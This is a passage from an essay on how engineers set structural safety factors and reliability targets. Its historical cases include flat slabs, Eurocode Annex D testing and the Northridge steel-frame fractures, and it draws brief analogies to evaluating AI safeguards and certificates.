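In the 1980 report, indices ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. Many beams and columns had values between 2.5 and 3.0 under the most common loads. The table gives the resulting targets and the main European one. The probabilities assume a bell curve and are for one part of a structure over 50 years.

| Code and loads | Target index | Notional failure probability |
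|---|---|---|
| US 1980, own weight with occupants or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| US 1980, with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| US 1980, with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |
| Eurocodes, medium consequences of failure | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |

Failure here means the part reaches a defined limit, such as yielding, which needn't bring the building down. Neighbouring parts may take over some of the load, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

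The engineers set the low earthquake target because existing buildings had indices of about that size and seemed to perform acceptably. They did not argue that one failure in 25 is tolerable. They suggested that the profession could show that its simple wind and earthquake calculations were more conservative than they looked, justify the lower targets, or raise them. It could also ask whether the targets for ordinary loads were too high. They left that debate to the profession as a whole and kept the differences between the targets.

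Codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970, according to Vrouwenvelder (2023) in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*. The Eurocodes, the common European design standards, use a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years as their central target. The new edition keeps this value (Formichi, 2025, *The Second Generation Eurocodes*), though national authorities may choose another. The Eurocodes also give a roughly equivalent target of 4.7 for a single year (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019, *Calibrating Partial Factors*). An index of 4.7 means a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million per year, or 65 in a million over 50 years if the years are independent, compared with 72 in a million for an index of 3.8. Except for earthquakes, American rules vary the annual target with the number of people at risk, from 3.7 for a few to 4.4 for tens of thousands.

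Each target in the table is tied to the statistics and methods used to set it, and the same building can have a different index under other assumptions. The table therefore doesn't show that European buildings are 19 times as safe as American ones under ordinary loads.

Studies of the Eurocodes show how much these assumptions matter. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the reliability index for 810 design situations. The Eurocodes let each country choose among three rules for combining loads, and the weighted averages under these rules were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target. Nadolski and colleagues also found that the recommended factors gave steel structures less reliability than the target. But *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* found averages generally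 above the target.

Reliability varies more between designs than between studies. Under the rule with the highest average, Köhler and colleagues found reliability indices from 2.4 to 4.5 for designs that all comply with the same code. These correspond to notional failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. Even when designs meet a target on average, the average may therefore be a poor guide to a particular building's reliability.

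### Can probabilities replace safety factors?

If engineers can calculate a probability of failure, they might drop safety factors and design directly for an acceptable probability. The main objection is that a safety factor also protects against dangers the calculation omits. *Safety Factors* lists five things the extra strength is meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can collect statistics on loads and materials and test how far a theory's predictions are off, but they have no statistics on ways of failing that nobody has thought of.

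In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure helps, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

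A probability calculation can leave out design errors, as the comparison of methods A and B shows. Suppose an error halves the strength of whichever method the designer chose. By the logarithmic formula, A then has a 34% probability of failure and B has a 20% probability. B is now safer because it started with more strength. If the chance of such an error is above about 2%, B is safer overall, even though A has a much better index. An engineer who looked only at the index would still choose A, because the index has no term for such errors.

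Engineers disagree about whether safety factors are meant to cover mistakes. NASA tells its designers that its factor of 1.5 does not cover modelling errors, bad design or the accidental use of the wrong material, which other procedures must deal with. Extra strength may still help when a mistake gets through, but a factor of 1.5 is too small to cover an error that halves a part's strength.

The engineers who calibrate codes accept much of the objection. Their answer has several parts:

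- Designers keep using safety factors. Probabilities only help committees choose the numbers, and Galambos stresses that judgement and experience remain crucial to the choice.
- Uncertainty about theories goes into the calculation as extra scatter. Where data are lacking, engineers can estimate the scatter from the range in which they expect about 95% of values to lie.
- Gross human error stays outside the calculation. Formichi points out that the Eurocodes make no allowance for it in their factors. They rely on checks of the design and inspection of the building work instead.
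- Structures should also be robust, so that an unforeseen event doesn't cause damage out of proportion to its cause. If one column fails, for instance, the whole building shouldn't follow.

In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) observes that the probabilistic approach should in principle handle every kind of uncertainty, yet engineers still use robust design and quality assurance alongside it. For example, an engineer could assign a probability to someone leaving out half the reinforcing bars, but checking the bars before the concrete covers them is more useful. In 1993, as the European codes were arriving, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much attention to partial safety factors, the separate factors for loads and materials, disguises the real risk of failure, because gross errors in design or construction endanger the public most.

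Calibration to existing practice offers another defence. Buildings designed to the old codes had to survive mistakes and surprises as well as the loads in the statistics. New designs of about the same strength should have the same protection, even if nobody can say how large it is. The argument fails where calibration reduces strength, as it did for anyone who had been using the heavier of Galambos's two beams. Beal, a practising engineer, compares cutting safety factors to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff. Buildings may not carry their full design loads for many years, so a country could build thousands under a new rule before anyone learned it was unsafe.

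Code committees share some of this caution. Köhler and colleagues recalculated the Eurocode factors to bring designs closer to the target. They lowered the factor for a structure's permanent weight from 1.35 to 1.19 and replaced the single factor of 1.5 for variable loads with 1.60 for occupants, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The new factors would have nearly halved the spread of the index, but the committee didn't adopt them. Formichi, its chair, quotes three reasons from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a 2024 report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre: the theory behind the new values is open to question, the record of existing buildings shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

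When the calculation and the record disagreed, the committee followed the record. Doorn and Hansson recommend something close to this, so the two sides disagree less than the title of their paper suggests. Both use probabilities to compare designs, and neither trusts them to cover everything. The weakness of following the record is that structural failures are rare and most result from human error, so engineers can learn little from a good record about whether the factor for snow should be 1.5 or 2.35.

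### What AI developers would need

To calibrate a safety factor, engineers need a load and a strength they can measure in the same units, statistics on both, and a record of designs that people accept as safe enough.

Measuring strength lets engineers learn about failure from very few tests. Galambos's figures for continuous beams drew on 41 tests that compared each beam's actual strength with its predicted strength. If the testers had recorded only that all 41 beams held their expected load, they could have concluded from the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 7% of beams fail. Measuring each beam's strength lets engineers estimate much smaller probabilities, provided they are right about the shape of the probability curve beyond their data.

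Some AI systems have a comparable measure of strength. For the factory's image classifier, the load is how much sensor noise changes a photograph, and the strength is the smallest change that alters the network's answer. A certificate gives a lower bound on that strength. If these lower bounds averaged 3.5 times the load, with the same scatters as in method B, the index would be about 3.5.

The shop's refund model has no such measure. Its reply to a customer is either misleading or not, and nobody can say that an acceptable reply had twice the strength it needed. Protection against fraud might be measured by effort. The strength of a safeguard would be the hours that skilled testers need to defeat it, and the load would be the hours that fraudsters are willing to spend. Both can be measured, at least roughly. But unlike a steel beam, a safeguard can become weaker when people learn about it.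 If someone publishes a method that defeats it, the next fraudster may need only minutes.

Developers have more statistics on loads than structural engineers do, since a popular model receives more requests in a day than any survey of office floors could record. Records of these requests describe ordinary users well but attackers poorly. Statistics on strength go out of date faster than in construction, because developers often update their models, whereas a steel mill can produce the same grade for decades.

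The record of accepted designs is the hardest thing for AI developers to supply. Even in construction it has gaps. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so their true reserves of strength are generally unknown. But in 1980 American engineers could draw on decades of buildings, and they broadly agreed that common designs were satisfactory. Developers of spam filters or parcel-sorting systems may be able to say something similar about their products. Frontier models change too quickly to build up such a record, and there is no general agreement that they are safe enough now. A committee that took its targets from today's models would be adopting a level of risk that nobody had decided to accept.

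## How did codes admit methods that nobody could yet prove?

A new kind of structure has no record of accepted designs to calibrate against, and sometimes no agreed theory either. Building departments have still allowed such structures, usually on condition that they pass tests. One well-documented case is the flat slab, a concrete floor that rests directly on columns without beams. *The Design of Flat Slab Structures* (Faulkes, 1974) describes how American engineers built hundreds of flat slabs while disagreeing about whether the laws of mechanics applied to them.

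### Turner's floors

Concrete is weak in tension, so engineers put steel bars in it wherever the load will stretch it. At first they built with reinforced concrete as they did with timber, resting slabs on beams and beams on columns. In 1905 the American engineer C.A.P. Turner proposed leaving the beams out and running bars across the slab in four directions. This saved material and the expensive wooden moulds that beams require.

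Turner built his first flat slab in Minneapolis in 1906. The city's building department permitted it only as an experimental structure, and the floor had to carry almost three times its design load without sagging more than 5/8 inch. With two adjacent panels loaded, it sagged 1/4 inch.

In Switzerland, Robert Maillart also started from experiments, because he thought a purely theoretical approach was not feasible. In 1908 he built trial slabs in his company's yard. In 1910 he built a larger, nine-panel slab, placed a one-tonne load at many points on it, and compared its deflection with that of simple beams. He then began selling flat-slab buildings.

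Between 1906 and 1913, American builders used flat slabs in 80% of buildings designed for floor loads of 100 pounds per square foot or more. By 1914 Turner claimed between 1,000 and 2,000 structures of his own. Clients were still wary, and according to Turner they usually wanted a bond of $5,000 to $100,000 to guarantee that the finished floor would perform as promised.

They had good reason to ask for one. In 1910 Angus McMillan applied six design methods to the same 20-foot-square panel carrying 200 pounds per square foot.

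| Design method | Slab thickness | Steel per panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cantilever | 8 inches | 2,189 lb |
| Mensch | 8 inches | 2,120 lb |
| Turneaure and Maurer | 12 inches | 1,931 lb |
| McMillan | 8 inches | 1,084 lb |
| Grashof | 8 inches | 784 lb |
| Turner, at the steel stress he recommended | 8 inches | 718 lb |
| Turner, at the steel stress used for the other methods | 8 inches | 549 lb |

The cantilever method treats the slab around each column as a shelf that sticks out from the column and supports the rest of the floor at its edge. It required four times as much steel as Turner's method at the same steel stress, and three times as much as Turner would actually have used.

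Turner's main defence was his record. Gasparini (2002), in *Contributions of C.A.P. Turner*, notes that one of Turner's 1906 buildings is still standing. But by the 3/n rule, even 1,000 structures without a failure would show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such structures fail under the loads they have carried so far.

### What Nichols proved

In *Statical Limitations upon the Steel Requirement in Reinforced Concrete Flat Slab Floors* (1914), the Boston engineer J.R. Nichols gave a way to check any flat-slab design without knowing the stress at each point. Statics, the study of forces in balance, can't determine those stresses, but Nichols showed that it sets lower limits on them.

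His argument concerns the bending moment, which is a force multiplied by the distance over which it acts to bend something. A larger moment requires more steel. Take one square panel in the middle of a very large floor that carries the same load everywhere. Let W be the total load on the panel and L the distance between the centres of neighbouring columns. If the columns are very thin, the argument goes as follows:

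1. Consider the half of the panel between a row of columns and the line midway to the next row. It carries a load of W/2, centred at a distance of L/4 from the columns.
2. The floor is the same on both sides of the midway line, so neither side can hold the other up there. The same is true along the sides of the panel. The columns must therefore support the whole W/2.
3. The load pushes down and the columns push up with equal force, L/4 apart. Together they tend to turn the half-panel with a moment of W/2 × L/4, or WL/8.
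4. The half-panel doesn't turn, so the slab must be resisting. Its bending resistance over the columns and its bending resistance at the midway line must add up to WL/8.

Real flat slabs usually rest on columns that widen at the top into a capital. If the capital has diameter c, it supports the slab closer to the midway line, which reduces the moment. Nichols's formula for the total is

*M₀ = (WL/8) × (1 − 2c/3L)².*

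M₀ is called the static moment. The formula approximates a longer expression, and the error is below 1% as long as c is less than 0.3L.

For example, suppose a panel is 20 feet square, the capitals are 4 feet across, and the load including the slab's own weight is 300 pounds per square foot. The total load W is then 120,000 pounds, and WL/8 is 300,000 foot-pounds. The capitals reduce this by a quarter, to about 225,000 foot-pounds.

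The designer can choose how to divide the 225,000 between the columns and the middle of the panel, but can't change the total. Nichols compared this to being told that three stones weigh six pounds together. Nobody can then say what any one stone weighs, but the heaviest must weigh at least two pounds.

Turner designed for a moment of WL/50 over the columns, or 48,000 foot-pounds in this example. Statics allows this only if the middle of the panel resists the other 177,000 foot-pounds, but Turner's floors had much less steel than that would require.

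Nichols's proof doesn't certify that any floor is safe, because a slab with enough steel in total may have it in the wrong places. The proof can still expose a false claim, since any theory that gives a total moment below M₀ leaves out part of the load.

The proof also rests on assumptions, including that the surrounding floor doesn't squeeze the panel and make it act partly as an arch. In 1963 John Brotchie calculated that this squeezing could reduce the total moment by 17–20% if the panel's edges couldn't move at all. He also found that most of the reduction disappears when every panel is loaded, which is the case a designer has to plan for.

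AI research has results of the same type. A developer who claims strong privacy with less noise than Ertan and van Dijk's minimum for private training must either be wrong or be assuming a weaker attacker. The minimum doesn't show that any model is private.

### Why the tests seemed to refute statics

The published discussion of Nichols's paper was five times as long as the paper. One engineer complained that Nichols had reasoned deductively, which had been out of favour since Francis Bacon. Turner called the argument "the most unique combination of multifarious absurdities imaginable" and cited his own experience.

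Turner also had a theory, from a Minnesota professor, H.T. Eddy. When a material stretches in one direction, it usually gets thinner in the others, and Poisson's ratio measures by how much. Eddy wrongly assumed that this sideways change must come with a sideways stress. He also argued for a Poisson's ratio of 0.5 for reinforced concrete, which halved the calculated moment over the columns. Eddy accepted that in a beam the moment of the loads equals the moment of the internal resistance, but held that this wasn't true of slabs.

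Measurements seemed to support him. From 1910, engineers loaded the floors of real buildings, measured how much the steel bars stretched, and calculated the bending moment from that. Faulkes lists six such floors.

| Floor | Measured moment as a share of M₀ |
|---|---|
| Purdue test slab S | 74% |
| Western Newspaper Union | 72% |
| Purdue test slab J | 59% |
| Bell Street Warehouse | 40% |
| Shonk Building | 38% |
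| Sanitary Can building | 30% |

The engineers had measured the stretching correctly but misinterpreted it. To turn it into a moment, they used the formula

*M = f × A × jd,*

where f is the stress in the steel, A is the area of the bars, and jd is the distance between the pull in the steel and the push in the concrete. The formula assumes that the concrete carries no tension at all. That is roughly true at a crack, but between cracks the concrete still carries part of the pull, so the bars there stretch less. The instruments measured the average over a length of 8 to 15 inches, which included a lot of uncracked concrete.

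W.A. Slater demonstrated the error by testing 84 beams whose true moment he could calculate from the load. The measured steel stress was below the formula's value at every load up to the maximum the beam could carry. In beams with little steel, under ordinary loads, it could be as low as a quarter of that value. Flat slabs also had little steel, so a measurement of 30% or 40% of M₀ was no evidence against statics. Faulkes considers the other errors, such as ignoring the help that a loaded panel gets from unloaded neighbours, small by comparison.

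Slater published this in 1921 with H.M. Westergaard, who worked out that about 65% of the static moment in a panel acts over the column lines and 35% in the middle. In the example, the moment over the columns should therefore be about 146,000 foot-pounds, three times what Turner designed for. The cantilever method would have given about 192,000, so Turner's most cautious critics had overestimated this part of the moment.

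Eddy's theory had appeared to fit the measurements because both understated the moment. The critics who dismissed them were right, but nobody before Slater had explained what was wrong with the measurements.

The concrete did contribute, but a designer couldn't rely on it at higher loads. Between 1956 and 1963, researchers at the University of Illinois tested a quarter-scale floor with nine panels. Under its design load of 155 pounds per square foot, the floor had hardly cracked, and the steel stress was generally 4,000–5,000 pounds per square inch. At 225 pounds per square foot, the stress was generally 15,000–18,000. A 45% increase in load had more than tripled the stress in the steel. Extrapolating in a straight line from the design load would have given about 7,000.

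### Fifty years below the static moment

Before Slater's explanation, code committees had a proof that flat slabs needed a certain total strength and a growing number of tests that seemed to contradict it. They compromised by keeping Nichols's formula but reducing its coefficient of 1/8 (0.125). A joint committee of engineering societies chose 0.107, which is 85% of the static moment. In 1920 the American Concrete Institute (ACI) chose 0.09, or 72%, which reduced the required total in the example from 225,000 foot-pounds to 162,000.

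The ACI didn't correct the number after 1921, but in 1928 it limited the method to floors with at least three rows of panels in each direction and no panel more than 1.33 times as long as it was wide. This restriction was sensible because the only support for the 72% came from tests of such floors.

Many buildings fell outside these limits, so in 1929 a Californian committee began work on a more general method. The new method treated the slab and columns as a frame and calculated the moments from mechanics. Because the results satisfied statics, they were considerably larger than those of the tested method. The committee made the two methods agree by cutting the calculated moments over the columns by 40%.

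The ACI adopted a similar method in 1941. According to Hawkins (2017), it gave similar results to the older method for the floors that engineers had tested, but also covered floors with different properties. Engineers had adjusted the better theory to agree with a misreading of those few floors, so the discount became a general rule that applied even to buildings nobody had tested.

In 1963 the ACI raised the required moment by up to 15% for floors with narrow columns. In the same year, researchers who had tested a larger version of the Illinois floor still felt they had to say that the equations of statics were "applicable to flat slab structures, as they obviously must be". The 1971 code finally restored the full static moment, with the formula

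*M₀ = w × L₂ × Lₙ² / 8.*

Here w is the load per unit area, L₂ is the width of the panel, and Lₙ is the clear distance between column faces. Even this formula makes a favourable assumption about where the columns push up on the slab. For columns a quarter as wide as the span, a more cautious assumption gives a moment about 12% larger.

### What each side had right

Turner's floors could carry the loads in their tests, as he claimed, but Nichols was right that Turner's theory couldn't explain why. Each side tended to think its own point settled the matter. Turner's supporters took successful buildings as evidence for Eddy's theory, although a building can stand for reasons its designer doesn't understand.

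Later tests suggest that the 72% rule was tolerable but not harmless. Hatcher, Sozen and Siess describe a model floor built to the 1956 code in *Test of a Reinforced Concrete Flat Slab* (1969). Its overall safety was adequate, but its behaviour in ordinary service was marginal, and they warn that similar floors could crack and sag excessively under heavy permanent loads. This supports Turner only to a limited extent, because in the example the 1956 code would have required about 101,000 foot-pounds over the columns, twice as much as he designed for.

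Given what engineers knew in 1914, the best policy for building departments would probably have been to permit floors similar to the tested ones, require a load test for anything new, and refuse to use Eddy's theory for either. They could have done this without settling the argument. It would also have made clear that the conflict between statics and the measurements still needed an explanation, instead of hiding the conflict in a coefficient.

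Before AI developers relax a requirement because a test found no problem, they should check whether the test can detect the problem, as Slater did when he tried the measuring method on beams whose true moment he knew. Suppose a theorem implies that a privacy method must leak some information, but an extraction test finds no leak. The developer may be tempted to conclude that the theorem is too pessimistic and relax the requirement, but should first plant known secrets in the training data and see how many the test recovers.

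### Case-by-case approval

Modern building codes contain a general version of the permission that Turner obtained in 1906. The International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code* (2023), a model that many American states and cities adopt, lets a local building official approve methods that the code doesn't cover. Thomas sets out the conditions in *2024 IBC Update*. The alternative must at least match what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability, safety and fire safety. Any tests must be large enough in scale to predict how the finished construction will perform, and the tester must be acceptable to the official. The official can demand an independent review and must give written reasons for a refusal.

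The model code also has a shortcut for designs that meet a separate performance-based code, but the shortcut isn't available for structural materials or designs.

The City of Seattle's *2021 Seattle Building Code* sets out a default load test for construction that engineers can't design by an approved calculation. Suppose a company wants to use a new type of floor to carry 100 pounds per square foot in addition to the floor's own weight.

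1. The testers load a sample floor to at least 200 and leave the load in place for 24 hours.
2. They remove the load. Within another 24 hours, the floor must recover at least 75% of its maximum deflection.
3. They load it again until it fails or the load reaches 250.
4. The permitted load is the failure load divided by 2.5, or the highest load applied divided by 2.5 if the floor doesn't fail. A separate limit on sagging may reduce it further.

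If the floor fails at 225, the company may load it to only 90. If it is still intact at 250, the company may load it to 100, even if it could have carried 400. The rule is conservative because the permitted load is based only on strength that has been demonstrated.

The factor of 2.5 also has to cover much that the test leaves out. Other floors of the same type may be weaker than the sample, and 24 hours of loading is weak evidence of how a floor will perform over decades. The default test doesn't apply to parts that resist earthquakes. Some of these parts have had to pass special qualification tests since the Northridge earthquake of 1994.

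The equivalence requirement works because the code already prescribes acceptable floors, so the official can compare a new floor with them. No refund model has been prescribed, so an official would have nothing to compare the shop's model with. The shop could use its human staff as a benchmark by measuring how often they mislead customers or pay fraudsters. But a model may make the same mistake with thousands of customers at once, so it could be less safe than the staff even at the same error rate.

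### Special conditions and casting factors for aircraft

When an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes new requirements for that design, called special conditions. These are meant to make the aircraft as safe as the existing rules would make a conventional one.

The Boeing 787 shows how this can go wrong. The existing rules weren't written for its large lithium-ion batteries, so the FAA issued special conditions for them in 2007. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries overheated within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Authorities grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. The special conditions were reasonable, but to meet them Boeing relied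 on an analysis that missed how a fault in one cell could spread to others.

For a more familiar kind of uncertainty, the rules add a margin instead. A casting is a part made by pouring molten metal into a mould, and it may contain hidden pores that weaken it. American rules for large aeroplanes therefore multiply the strength that a casting must have by a casting factor, in addition to the usual safety factor of 1.5. For a casting whose failure could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer can choose between several combinations of margin and evidence:

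| Casting factor | Main evidence required, besides inspection of every casting | Combined with the usual 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A strength test of one casting | 2.25 |
| 1.25 | Strength tests of three castings | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | Proof that the process gives metal as consistent as rolled or forged metal | 1.5 |

A manufacturer that knows little about its castings can still use them if it makes them heavier. It can then decide whether lighter castings would justify the cost of learning more. An AI developer could have a similar choice if the limits on a model's use depended on the evidence about it. For instance, the shop might cap refunds at £50 a day after a brief trial and at £500 after a longer one. This works only if the cap limits the harm. A cap on refunds reduces the loss from fraud, but no obvious cap would prevent the harm from dangerous medical advice.

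### Design by testing in the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes put numbers on how much strength an engineer must give up for having done only a few tests. Annex D of *EN 1990* (2002) covers parts whose strength the engineer gets from tests instead of an established formula. The basic rule is

*claimed strength = m × (1 − k × V).*

Here m is the average strength in the tests, V is the relative scatter, and k is a factor that increases as the number of tests decreases. The aim is usually to estimate the characteristic strength, which about 95% of parts should exceed. Designers then divide it by the ordinary safety factor for the material. The engineer uses a lower k if the scatter is already known from earlier work than if it has to be estimated from the new tests.

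Suppose the average strength is 100 and the scatter is 10%.

| Number of tests | k, scatter known | Claimed strength | k, scatter unknown | Claimed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 76.9 | not allowed | none |
| 3 | 1.89 | 81.1 | 3.37 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 82.0 | 2.33 | 76.7 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 82.8 | 1.92 | 80.8 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 83.3 | 1.73 | 82.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 83.6 | 1.64 | 83.6 |

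With three tests and no earlier knowledge, the engineer may claim only 66.3, because three results might agree closely by luck. Seven more tests with the same average and scatter would raise the claim to 80.8. Further tests would add very little.

Knowing the scatter helps more than running a few extra tests. Annex D advises that using a cautious upper estimate of the scatter is often better than treating it as unknown. If earlier work on similar parts suggests that the scatter is at most 15%, three tests support a claim of about 72, compared with 66.3 without that earlier work.

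The discount is much larger when the engineer derives the final design strength directly from the tests instead of applying the ordinary safety factor, because only about one in a thousand parts should then be weaker than the claimed strength.

| Number of tests | k, scatter known | Claimed strength | k, scatter unknown | Claimed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.36 | 56.4 | not allowed | none |
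| 4 | 3.44 | 65.6 | 11.40 | −14.0 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 66.3 | 7.85 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 67.7 | 4.51 | 54.9 |
| 30 | 3.13 | 68.7 | 3.44 | 65.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.04 | 69.6 | 3.04 | 69.6 |

If strengths follow a bell curve, the negative strength means that four tests can't support any claim by this route. If the logarithms of the strengths follow a bell curve instead, the same tests support a claim of about 32. Either way, the engineer is using four results to describe a part much weaker than any tested. Annex D generally recommends the route through the characteristic strength, where the ordinary safety factor reflects experience that the new tests can't provide.

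These factors correspond to a confidence level of about 75%, which is less cautious than the 95% given by the 3/n rule. In roughly one set of tests in four, the claimed characteristic strength would be too high. The ordinary safety factor provides some protection against this.

Engineers can also use Annex D to admit an unproven formula. They compare its predictions with strengths measured in tests, correct the formula for its average error, and treat the remaining errors as extra scatter. Suppose beams are on average 10% stronger than a formula predicts, with a scatter of 8% around the corrected prediction. If the material and dimensions add a scatter of 6%, the total scatter is √(0.08² + 0.06²), or 10%. Nobody has to prove the formula, but the remaining errors lower the strength that designers can claim.

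Annex D also requires engineers to write down their predictions before testing and to look for an explanation if the results differ significantly. Under that rule, engineers who found only 30% of the static moment in the Sanitary Can building would have had to investigate before anyone used the result to justify a smaller coefficient.

The same arithmetic could apply to an AI safeguard if its strength is measured by how long skilled testers take to defeat it. Suppose five teams take 100 hours on average, with a scatter of 40%. If the times follow a bell curve, the characteristic strength is 100 × (1 − 2.33 × 0.4), or about 7 hours. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, it is about 38 hours. Five teams are too few to show which distribution is right, so a cautious developer would claim 7 hours. That claim would hold only for attackers like the testers, because Annex D treats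 results as valid only for the conditions tested.

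## Why did codes later raise some margins and lower others?

Annex D sets how much strength engineers may claim from a few tests of one part. A code's general rules rest on older evidence, and committees may leave them unchanged for decades. When committees revise a rule, they may raise or lower the margin. American codes became stricter about welded steel frames after an earthquake cracked many of them in 1994. NASA's advice on thin-walled cylinders and a US rule on cooling nuclear reactors became more flexible after research showed that the old calculations were usually too pessimistic.

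### The steel frames that cracked in 1994

Some steel buildings resist sideways forces through stiff joints between beams and columns rather than through diagonal braces or solid walls. A typical beam has horizontal plates, called flanges, along its top and bottom and a vertical plate, called the web, between them. In the 1970s and 1980s, builders in the western United States usually welded the flanges to the column and bolted the web to it.

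Engineers designed these frames for only a fraction of the force that a severe earthquake would exert on them if they always sprang back into shape. The engineers relied on ductility, the ability to bend permanently without losing strength. The ends of the beams were supposed to absorb the earthquake's energy by bending back and forth. According to Hamburger, Hooper and colleagues, in *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, engineers believed that each joint could bend permanently by 0.02 radians (just over one degree) or more. Many thought that an earthquake couldn't bring such a building down.

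The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. Hamburger describes in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* how workers at the half-built Getty museum noticed cracks in joints that were still exposed. In Santa Clarita's city hall, a broken bolt fell on an engineer's head when he opened a ceiling. Inspectors eventually found visible fractures in more than 20 buildings, a few of which had damage in more than half their joints. Ultrasonic tests found flaws in well over 100 buildings.

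Mahin's *Lessons from damage to steel buildings during the Northridge earthquake* notes that these fractures caused no deaths or complete collapses. But some joints had broken while the steel around them had hardly bent. The frames therefore lacked the ductility that had justified designing them for reduced forces, and nobody knew how they would perform in a stronger earthquake.

### Why earlier tests had missed the weakness

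In 1972 Popov and Stephen published tests in which joints of this kind performed well, and the design became standard. Later construction differed from what the early tests represented. Hamburger and colleagues explain that early frames had stiff joints at nearly every column, so the beams could be small, and researchers mostly tested small beams. As labour became more expensive, designers used fewer stiff joints and larger beams. For the same rotation, a deeper beam strains its flanges and welds more.

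The steel also became stronger than designers had asked for. In the 1980s, mills changed their production methods, and beams sold with a minimum yield stress of 36,000 pounds per square inch often yielded at about 50,000. This extra strength can change which part fails first. Suppose a weld can carry 100 units of load and the beam is meant to start bending permanently at 80. If the beam's steel is stronger than specified by the same proportion, the beam won't bend permanently until the load reaches 111, so the weld will break first.

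The welds also had problems. Builders most often used a filler metal with little resistance to cracking. Welders often sat on top of the beam to weld the bottom flange and had to stop and restart each pass at the web, which left defects where the stress was highest. A steel bar behind the weld hid the defects, and ultrasonic inspection was unreliable there.

Some of the evidence was unfavourable even before 1994. SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* summarises interviews with engineers who had worked on the damaged buildings. Most now believed that the qualification tests had not represented changing conditions on building sites. Before the earthquake, engineers had been too optimistic about the test results and "tended to forget poor results". A few had doubted that the welds would hold but felt they had no grounds to reject the code's assumptions.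 FEMA's *Connection Performance* adds that past research had not considered many of the ways the joints could fail.

The buildings' record in earlier earthquakes was also much weaker than it looked. Steel frames seemed undamaged after several moderate earthquakes between 1971 and 1989, but inspections were often cursory because fireproofing covered the joints. The SAC interviews mention columns on which someone had chalked "OK" without removing the fireproofing. Inspectors found a few fractures in 1971 and 1989, but according to Hamburger nobody understood their significance or told the profession about them. After Northridge, researchers found that several earlier earthquakes had caused similar damage.

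By then the joint was trusted enough that the 1988 *Uniform Building Code* required it in earthquake-resisting frames unless the engineer proved that another joint would perform adequately. Alternatives also had to withstand 1.25 times the connection forces. This penalty steered engineers towards a design whose evidence was out of date, though it looked conservative because it demanded more from unfamiliar designs.

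### Prequalified joints and compulsory tests

After the earthquake, an emergency change removed the standard joint from the code. Anyone who wanted to build a frame with stiff joints now had to show by testing that the joints would perform acceptably. Few projects could afford the tests, so new frames of this type were impractical for a time.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency funded $12 million of research into the problem, including more than 120 full-scale tests. Popov, who had helped to establish the old joint, also investigated its failure. *Studies in Steel Moment Resisting Beam-to-Column Connections for Seismic-Resistant Design* (Blackman and Popov, 1995) reports brittle failures in more than 150 buildings, many of which complied with the standards of the time.

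The research led to a system with two routes to approval:

1. A designer can choose a prequalified joint. A committee has already reviewed tests of the joint and published limits on its dimensions, materials and welding. Inside those limits the designer doesn't need new tests.
2. A designer who wants to use another joint, or exceed the limits, must run qualification tests. The American steel institute's seismic rules require at least two specimens for the most ductile type of frame, with beams at least 90% as deep as those in the building. The testers push each specimen back and forth by increasing amounts. It must tolerate a sideways movement of 4% of the storey height, or 16 cm in a four-metre storey, while keeping at least 80% of the beam's nominal bending strength.

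Hamburger and colleagues introduced this system in their 2000 guidelines, which a national standard has since replaced. One prequalified joint in the guidelines is deliberately weaker than the old design in one place. The fabricator cuts curved pieces out of the beam's flanges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends at the cuts before the weld reaches its limit. In the earlier example, the cuts might reduce the load at which the beam bends from 111 to 85. A larger safety factor on the beam would have raised that load and made the weld more likely to break.

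The size limit on test specimens would be useful for AI too. Researchers often develop safeguards on small models because experiments on them cost less. Under a similar rule, a safeguard that worked on a model with one billion parameters wouldn't qualify for use on one a hundred times larger. The developer would have to repeat the test on a model close to the size of the one it planned to release.

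### A failure that a larger factor would not have prevented

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington state, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Engineers had designed it to withstand the steady sideways push of much stronger winds. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so a steady wind of 100 miles per hour would have pushed more than five times as hard.

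The bridge failed by a mechanism that this calculation left out. Its deck was unusually narrow and shallow, and it began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck, which fed more energy into the motion until the deck tore apart. Doubling the safety factor on steady wind pressure would have made the deck stronger sideways, but the calculation would still have omitted twisting. The replacement bridge had a wider deck and much deeper trusses, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel.

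A certificate can have the same limitation. If the shop's image classifier is certified for changes of up to 8 steps in each colour value, doubling that range won't stop a fraudster from persuading the refund model by email.

### Does success erode margins?

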